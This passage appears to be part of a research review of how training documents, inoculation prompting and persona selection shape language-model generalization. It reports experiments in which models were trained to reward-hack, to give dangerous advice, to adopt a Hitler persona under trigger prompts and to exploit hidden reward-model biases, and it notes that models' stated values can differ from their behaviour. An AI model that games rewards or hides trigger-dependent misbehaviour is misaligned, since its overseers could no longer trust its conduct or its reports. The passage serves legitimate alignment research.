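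The documents may also have been a poor match for the training. The essay in *Scientific American* praises AI systems that find loopholes and report them to their developers, but the model was rewarded for exploiting loopholes, not for reporting them. It could have accepted the whole essay and still regarded its own behavior as cheating. The model rated its own hacking favorably, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

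### Adding an association and overriding one

A second set of documents had the intended effect. Jose and Stastny generated about 19,000 documents stating that AI systems that reward-hack also tend to be consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their results. One was a museum label about an invented study of 137 models. They trained Llama on these documents and then taught it to reward-hack, after which it gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to moral questions much more often. Training on the documents alone or on reward hacking alone had little effect.

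The couplings experiments showed the same pattern. Jose and Stastny also cite a study in which documents linked preferences about cheese with pro-American values, and training one then produced the other. They conclude that documents can add a new association that guides later training, but cannot reliably override an old one of similar strength. The documents about approval contained more than three times as many tokens as those about consequentialism, so the failure was not due to a smaller amount of text.

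The distinction between new and old associations is less clear than it sounds because, as the researchers acknowledge, the documents that failed also added a new association, between reward hacking and helpfulness. The experiments also had different criteria for success, since one needed a behavior to appear and the other needed many kinds of bad behavior not to appear. Both used one model and one set of programming problems. But the idea that early associations are hard to replace has other support. Tice and colleagues cite research in which models resisted further training and went back to tendencies learned in pretraining.

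People sometimes keep old derived relations after an experimenter reverses the trained links. Similarly, Llama's statements about reward hacking changed, but learning to hack still led to other misconduct.

However, the experimenters in the human studies had trained the original links, so they knew which ones to reverse, and they rewarded only the new choices. Nobody knows exactly which pretraining texts connect reward hacking with misalignment, and the documents did not train the model against that connection. In later experiments, most participants reversed all the relations once they had fully learned the new links. A closer comparison would use documents to link reward hacking with consequentialism, reverse that link with new documents, and only then teach the model to hack.

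### Changing the prompt during training

Approval of hacking worked when it was given in a prompt, although it had failed in documents. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that makes an unwanted behavior acceptable, and remove it afterward. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts asked the model to hack because this would help the developers understand their environments, and called hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such prompts learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

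Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain this by how much training has to change the model. If a model rarely behaves badly, training has to make it more prone to do so, and that change may affect its behavior everywhere. If the prompt already makes the bad behavior likely, less change is needed, which explains why a prompt has to fit the behavior to work. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same title, also report that prompts that bring out a behavior more strongly tend to prevent it better after training.

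The amount of change cannot be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny's documents also made the model quicker to start hacking but did not protect it. An important difference may be that developers can remove a prompt. A model can learn to behave badly when the prompt is present and behave well without it, but the documents provided no such cue. The prompt also asked the model to hack, so hacking became a way of following instructions, whereas the documents only said that hacking was good.

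This resembles contextual control in people, as with the shapes that worked as rewards under one cue and punishments under another. But the cues that control an inoculated model can be much less precise. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the format of those answers. The researchers then trained ten copies with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This largely or completely stopped the behavior in nine of them when the prompt was absent, but with the prompt, these nine called themselves Hitler almost every time.

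Other prompts could also bring the behavior back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90 percent of answers from some copies of the model and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" had a substantial effect. A model that used the prompt's meaning should have avoided the behavior, so shared words probably explain this result better than a derived relation. With a different inoculation prompt, however, the behavior returned only when the test prompt was very similar to it.

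Inoculation prompting also differs from the human experiments in how the cue is trained. Human participants are taught to respond one way under one cue and another way under a different cue. Inoculation prompting typically shows the model the unwanted behavior with the prompt present, but not what to do in the same situation without the prompt. The cues in human experiments can also start out meaningless, whereas an inoculation prompt works because the model already understands it.

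The source of the training answers can affect how precisely a prompt's meaning determines whether it triggers misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the training answers, repeating the prompt later led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was about 12 percent, and prompts with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning did not cause misaligned answers.

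### Giving a new word a meaning

Documents can help with inoculation if they add a cue instead of trying to change the meaning of a familiar behavior. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a "quarantine" mode. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that shapes an assistant's behavior, they trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents about AI systems that behaved badly in quarantine mode and well otherwise.

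They later trained the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with prompts stating that it was in quarantine mode. When tested without the token, it gave bad advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. On other kinds of misalignment, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. Harmless habits from the same training, such as answering in German, still appeared outside quarantine mode.

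This result fits the distinction between adding associations and overriding them, because the token had no earlier associations for the documents to override. But O'Brien and colleagues had to put the token in the prompt during the harmful training. Jose and Stastny had hoped, more ambitiously, to protect a model from later training that developers did not know how to label.

The content of the documents explains only part of the benefit. The researchers also trained versions on documents in which quarantine mode had a harmless effect, such as making the AI talk about baking, or no effect. On average, these documents reduced bad advice by 9 percentage points and other misalignment by 13, compared with about 32 and 20 points for documents about bad behavior. Having a special mode in the prompt may therefore have been enough to help the model keep what it learned there separate. When the researchers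 used reinforcement learning instead of examples, the documents about harmless modes did not reliably prevent misalignment.

The boundary was again imprecise. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of bad advice from 21 to 51 percent, and "sandbox mode" raised it to 38 percent. These prompts had no such effect before the training on dangerous advice. The method also failed in a smaller model and had mixed results in a larger one. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with 1.8 billion, perhaps because the examples of bad behavior had become more prominent than the statement limiting them to quarantine mode.

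*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) proposes a variation on inoculation prompting in which developers train a new token to stand for the unwanted behavior, use it as the entire prompt during training, and delete it from the model before release. This should make it harder for anyone to bring back the behavior by accident. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented bad advice better than this variation did, and it prevented other misalignment about equally well.

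### When the training examples contradict the documents

Jose and Stastny's documents had to compete with associations from pretraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, mostly avoided this problem by inventing a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some documents described clerks who followed a charter that generally gave priority to crews with fewer recent voyages and never mentioned cost. Others described clerks who always chose the cheapest crews.

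After midtraining, the models were trained to act as assistants and then trained on 8,192 examples of assignments. In these examples, the charter and the lowest price always led to the same choice, so either motive could explain them. The tests then used cases where the motives led to different choices. In other versions of the models, 2 percent of the training examples (164) supported the motive that the documents had not taught. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the motive from its documents.

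| Motive in the documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples support the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The charter documents had determined how the model interpreted ambiguous examples, which is good evidence that they guided later training. But 164 examples undid most of the effect of 190 million tokens of these documents. Results were similar for other model sizes and amounts of text.

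This result is less surprising than it looks, because once the conflicting examples are included, the charter gives the wrong answer in 164 cases and the lowest price gives the right answer in all of them. Training a model to fit these examples favors a switch to the lowest price, so the switch is not evidence that the documents had taught the motive only superficially. The experiment does show that a few mistakes in later training could defeat the documents' purpose.

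The model that had switched to the cheapest crews still described the charter accurately and said it preferred following rules to making a profit. The Llama model's stated opinion didn't match its behavior either, because its opinion of reward hacking had changed without the desired change in what it did. Asking a model what it values is therefore a poor way to check either kind of training.

The charter documents' effect also depended on the type of later training. With a Gemma 4 model and ambiguous examples, the documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the documents raised it by only 8 points. With reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

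Larger-scale training at OpenAI also weakened the effects of documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI that Tice and colleagues had published. The researchers trained models similar to o4-mini on one kind or the other, then trained them to reason about mathematics and programming. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still behaved better on questions close to those documents. In more realistic conversations, the two models usually scored about the same, and they did not differ significantly overall when working as agents. The experiment included no safety training after the documents, so it does not show how documents and safety training would work together.

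### Rules left out of training

Documents can also group many behaviors under one description. If a developer then trains a model to show some of these behaviors, it may show the others too because it has learned that they belong together. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their documents listed the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a language model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that they had left out of this training.

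Suppose the documents say that reward models favor answers that rhyme, contain lists of seven items or mention rivers. A model is trained to rhyme and to write lists of seven, and then begins to mention rivers too. This is transfer through membership in a class, because mentioning rivers is related to the trained habits only as another thing that reward models are said to favor. The trained habits could lead the model to adopt the aim of pleasing reward models, and that aim could lead it to mention rivers.

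A rhyme and a river call for different responses and cannot replace each other, as members of an equivalence class can. The documents may also supply the connections in both directions, by describing the biases as features of reward models and reward models as having those biases. A strict test would again compare two copies of the model, one trained on documents that named mountains instead of rivers. The researchers would also have to test both copies before training them on rhymes and lists, because the documents alone might make a model mention rivers more often.

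Baines and colleagues tested the same kind of transfer with the charter, which had seven clauses. This time the training examples clearly favored the charter over the lowest price. The examples required only five of the clauses, while the documents described all seven. GLM-4.5-Air learned the five trained clauses with or without the documents. On the other two, it followed the charter 53 percent of the time with the documents and 19 percent without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 percent.

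The comparison without charter documents shows that training on the five clauses alone could not have produced the whole effect. But some of the documents contained worked examples of the two untrained clauses as well as the rules. Replacing those examples with general descriptions reduced the benefit in both models, so membership in the charter may have contributed less than the original figures suggest.

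In another test, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". After models had read about eight such rules, the researchers trained them on programs that used four of the rules. At every model size, the models then followed those four rules more often and the other four less often. They may have learned from the programs that Python 4 code does not use the other four. If so, a developer who trains a model on only some of the behaviors it has read about may need to make sure that the examples do not seem to exclude the rest.

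## Derivation, association or persona: what carries the transfer

When a model trained to name owls also names acacias, at least four processes could be responsible. The model may represent how the two preferences are related and infer one from the other (derivation), or it may have learned only that they go together (association). Training may have changed its behavior broadly, with the acacia answer as one of many changes. Or training may have brought out a particular character whose traits include both preferences (persona selection). These explanations often predict the same result, so distinguishing them requires cases where their predictions differ.

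### Derivation

A model that derives a relation has to use what the relation means, not just the fact that two items are connected. Suppose a model learns that Pell is the opposite of Morrin, both invented characters, and then learns to write long answers as Morrin. If it applies the relation, it should write short answers as Pell. A relation that supports no inference about answer length, such as Pell having once lived next door to Morrin, should not change the length of its answers as Pell.

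Models can apply relations stated in a prompt. Both GPT OSS models solved more than 96 percent of Raemaekers and colleagues' problems on transformation of function. There is less evidence that models can apply relations stored in their weights. The best evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' family experiment, in which giving a woman a new husband also changed the related facts in some models. *Behavioral Couplings* did not test opposition, so its results don't show whether the models used the content of a relation or only the pairing of two behaviors.

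### Association

If a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and that Raul lives in Paris, it will probably infer that Raul speaks French. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined whether models make the same kind of inference when the pairing is arbitrary, for example when everyone from one country programs in Java.

The researchers fine-tuned five models on invented names. Every dataset paired each of five facts, such as cities, with one implication, such as a language. The training data included the fact for every name but the implication for only a fifth of them. The researchers then tested the models on the implications for the remaining names.

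The table shows the average position of the right answer when the model's ten possible answers are ranked by probability. Zero means the right answer always came first. A model that recognized the five answers of the right kind but guessed among them would average 2.

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
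|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models almost always ranked the real language first. They did worse with arbitrary pairings, but 17 of those 20 scores were better than 2, some only slightly. As few as four complete examples per pairing could be enough.

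Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary inferences hallucinations. The term is a little harsh, because a learner that had seen only Java programmers from Raul's country would have some reason to expect Raul to use Java. The wrong languages are a clearer case of hallucination, since the models had probably learned in pretraining which language people speak in Paris.

The researchers trace both kinds of inference to the way a transformer stores information. One set of weights, the value matrix, extracts information from each token, and another, the output matrix, turns it into support for possible answers. Theorists often simplify the model by combining the two into a single matrix. The simplified model can represent the same answers, but training leads it to different ones.

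An example shows why. Alice and Raul both live in Paris. The training data includes the city and language for Alice but only the city for Raul, so no training question determines *x*, the support that Raul's name gives to "French".

| | Input Alice | Input Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Output "Paris" | 1 | 1 |
| Output "French" | 1 | *x* |

With a single matrix, training favors the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here that norm is √(3 + *x*²), which is smallest when *x* is 0, so the model doesn't favor French over another language. With separate matrices, training favors the smallest nuclear norm, as in Ma and colleagues' proof about reversed links. Here that norm is √(3 + *x*² + 2|*x* − 1|), which falls from 2.24 when *x* is 0 to 2 when *x* is 1. The model fills in Raul's language because the same pattern then fits both people.

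This example fixes the trained entries at exactly 1 and leaves out the other cities and the words for the relations. The full theorem concerns the margin by which the right implication beats each wrong answer. Suppose each pairing has *m* names with both facts and *k* names with only the first. Under certain regularity conditions, the margin with separate matrices is at least the smaller of √(*m*/*k*) and 1, which is 0.5 if a fifth of the names have both facts. With a single matrix, the right implication ties with the other implications.

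One-layer models trained on 80 names behaved as predicted. Both versions learned the training facts perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices could supply the missing implications.

This calculation would give the same result if "French" were replaced with "Java", so it doesn't depend on whether living in Paris is a reason to speak French. A model trained to name owls is in a similar position to Raul, because it shares one trait with Acaciawl and is tested on another. But Huang and colleagues tested facts about named people, not the model's own behavior. Association also doesn't explain why a relation such as "more than" should change a response, a weakness it shares with the pairing objection in human research.

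### A general shift

Fine-tuning may also push a model in one direction on almost every input. Wang and colleagues examined whether a single steering vector could account for several cases of out-of-context reasoning in Gemma 3 12B. Besides the hidden cities and functions, they used two tasks about risk. In one, they trained the model always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, without telling it which was which, and then tested whether it would describe itself as risky or cautious.

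The researchers fine-tuned a single layer and examined what the new weights added to its activity. They compared these additions at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the risk, city and function tasks, the additions nearly always lay along the same line, even in the unrelated passage. When the model had learned to be cautious, the words closest to this direction included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce".

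Steering vectors extracted from the fine-tuned layer reproduced some of the effect, though less reliably. Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed fine-tuning on these three tasks. This supports the researchers' view that training mostly pushes the model toward a concept it already has.

However, only the risk vector is a general shift. The researchers added it just before the model's answer, whatever the question was. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared. A vector that pushes the model toward Tokyo only at "City 12345" links one label to one concept, which is closer to association.

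The other risk task shows that even a constant vector can have different effects on different inputs. The model learned to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to play safe otherwise. A vector always added at the same position produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, probably because the trigger changed how the rest of the model responded to the vector. Neither this vector nor ordinary fine-tuning enabled the model to report that it had a trigger.

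In *Behavioral Couplings*, too, steering produced the linked behavior only in models trained on the documents, so it must have acted on an existing link.

Narrow training can still spread broadly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often they did so in others. The two rates usually followed the formula

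Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ *α* + *β*Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *p* is the rate in the trained subject and *q* the rate in another. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so that 16 percent becomes about −1, 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The slope *β* measures how quickly the behavior spreads as the model learns it.

For each pair of subjects, the five models fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or training length mostly moved a model along the line, reducing the spread by reducing what the model had learned. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate, especially for unsafe advice, where they typically explained about two thirds of the variation.

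When the models learned unsafe medical advice, changing which layers were trained changed the slope. The slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If the rate of unsafe medical advice rose from 50 to 84 percent, a do-it-yourself rate that started at 16 percent would rise to about 36 percent with the steeper slope and 26 percent with the shallower one. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behavior was about as common in new subjects as in the trained one.

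These results make a simple steering account less convincing. Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering toward unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, but its slope did not change consistently with depth. Fine-tuning must therefore do something that adding a vector to the same layer does not.

The results also affect any comparison between two copies of a model. If one copy learned to rhyme about Orlune better than the other, it might rhyme more about Tavik even without a link between the towns. Researchers should therefore compare copies that have learned the trained behavior equally well.

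### Persona selection

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what this character is like. If an example has input *x* and answer *y*, characters likely to give that answer become more probable. In symbols,

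*P*(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(character) × *P*(*y* | *x*, character).

Suppose a model trained on text about Acaciawl gives such a character a probability of 1 in 1,000. Acaciawl always names the owl, while other characters do so one time in ten. If each answer counts as separate evidence, every owl answer multiplies the odds by ten. After three answers the odds are about even, and after six they are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of Acaciawl, who also prefers acacias. Training on answers that name a cat would lower the odds of Acaciawl, who never gives that answer.

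These numbers are invented, but they show why documents might have no visible effect until the model learns one of the character's behaviors. They also fit the suggestion that writing style caused Ducky's failure in the reverse direction, because serious, plain prose is evidence against a character who talks like a rubber duck.

The same reasoning could explain inoculation prompting. Writing insecure code without being asked suggests malice, but writing it on request suggests only a willingness to follow instructions. Marks and colleagues also cite research on GPT-4o, which found that an internal feature that responded to quotations from morally questionable characters became more active in models with emergent misalignment. Strengthening the feature made misbehavior more common, and weakening it made misbehavior less common.

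The persona account is hard to test because the same answer can fit several characters. Someone who writes insecure code might be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and each would behave differently elsewhere. Once the results are in, it is easy to pick a character that fits them. Building the character beforehand, as in the couplings experiments, tests the account more fairly, although association also predicts their main result.

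The same disposition might come from different kinds of selection. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a character who lies, or switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its answers about the Olympics would be the same, but only the first character would be likely to lie about other things.

*The Persona Selection Model* presents the idea as a partial explanation. Training can teach abilities that no character had before, and the Assistant can vary with context. The model may also break character or portray the character badly. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the account harder to refute because any strange answer can count as a poor portrayal.

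Some dispositions also appear outside the Assistant's own answers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the model's task, with heads for a probability problem and tails for planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. In similar tests, the version without post-training usually favored neither outcome. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced how the model writes other text, or the model may have acquired preferences that don't belong only to a character.

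### Stories about other people

*Story Imprinting* is a more direct challenge because its training data contained stories about people and no examples of how the Assistant behaves. In one experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. After training on the stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones.

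In another experiment, the helpers in the stories gave good advice about spreadsheets, and only their body language suggested whether they liked or disliked the work. Kimi-K2.6 then chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66 percent of the time after stories about liking the work, 16 percent after stories about disliking it, and 43 percent after neutral stories. The stories about liking spreadsheets also made the model more willing to choose logic puzzles, which repeated phrases can't easily explain because no story mentioned puzzles.

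The researchers doubt that persona selection can explain such results, because a story about someone else isn't direct evidence about the Assistant. They also doubt that any character from pretraining responds to "don't" by mentioning bees. They propose that the model learns to associate an internal state with a behavior. If a conversation puts the model in a state similar to the one it had while reading about a helpful person, it produces the associated behavior.

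The researchers' most carefully matched experiment used stories that differed only in the name of the helper's university. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirk of helpers from elite universities in 49.6 percent of conversations, compared with 21.7 percent for helpers from other universities. They infer that the model represents the Assistant as more similar to the elite group. This is plausible, but they measured similarity only by how much behavior transferred. To test this, they would need to measure the similarity of the internal states first and use it to predict the transfer.

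Persona selection could also account for the stories with a small change. Training may have changed how the model predicts helpful people will act, and the Assistant was already a helpful person. In that case, the character would have stayed the same but gained a new trait.

### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the four explanations. A plus sign means the reported results fit a prediction, a minus sign means they conflict with it, and ± means they are mixed. A question mark means the listed results are not enough to tell whether the prediction holds.

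| Test | Derivation | Association | General shift | Persona selection | Results that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed link, facts | Succeeds (−) | Fails if trained in one order (+) | No clear prediction (?) | No clear prediction (?) | Close to 0% for new facts in large pretrained models |
| Reversed link, behaviors | Succeeds if the relation is valid in reverse (±) | Succeeds if the documents used both orders (±) | No specific transfer (−) | Succeeds unless the answers are out of character (+) | *Behavioral Couplings*: 100%, 97% and 0% |
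| Chain, facts | Succeeds (−) | Depends on how the links were learned (?) | No specific transfer (+) | No clear prediction (?) | Chance when models learned both facts separately and answered directly |
| Chain, behaviors | Succeeds (+) | Succeeds (+) | No specific transfer (−) | Succeeds if the traits seem to belong together (+) | *Behavioral Couplings*: 100%, 71% and 64% |
| Opposition | Behavior reverses (?) | Behavior stays the same (?) | Behavior stays the same (?) | Behavior reverses if the model can portray the opposite character (?) | Success with relations in the prompt, which involved no trained disposition |
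| Arbitrary pairing | No transfer without a stated rule (−) | Transfer (+) | No specific transfer (−) | Transfer if one character has both traits (+) | Huang and colleagues: 17 of 20 scores better than guessing; *Story Imprinting*: bees and crows |
| Unrelated prompts or training | No change (±) | No change without shared cues (±) | Broad change (±) | Change only where the character differs (+) | Linked behavior in 0–10% of answers after other training; unsafe advice spreads between subjects |

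Association and persona selection fit the results best, but they make the same prediction for most rows. The couplings experiments can't easily distinguish them, because each document gave both behaviors to the same character or type of character.

A better test would pair the behaviors without giving both to the same character. Every document could describe twins, one of whom loves owls and the other acacias. If association alone carries the transfer, training a model to favor owls should also make it name acacias. If persona selection is responsible, the model should become more like the first twin and should not start naming acacias.

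Opposition would separate derivation from association, but not necessarily from persona selection. A model that portrays Pell as Morrin's opposite still has to work out what the opposite of Morrin's habit is. The model might then adopt a character through persona selection and work out that character's behavior through derivation.

### During training or when the model answers

Each explanation also has to account for when the transfer happens. In Huang and colleagues' one-layer model, it happens during training, so the weights already connect Raul with French before anyone asks about him. Because the model doesn't look up his city and then the language spoken there, changing his city later might leave his language unchanged.

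Other transfer must happen when the model answers, because prompts alone could bring out linked behaviors in the couplings experiments and could change which quirk appeared after the story training.

In persona selection, training can make one character more likely, and the model then produces that character's other traits when a question calls for them. But repeated practice might also strengthen those traits directly.

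Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing the link after the behavior has transferred. Suppose a model has learned to name owls and now also names acacias. Researchers could train it on new documents stating that Acaciawl now prefers birches, without training it on any answers about trees. If the model still relies on what it learned about Acaciawl, it should start naming birches. If it keeps naming acacias even though it can correctly report Acaciawl's new preference, the earlier training has probably given the model its own preference for acacias.
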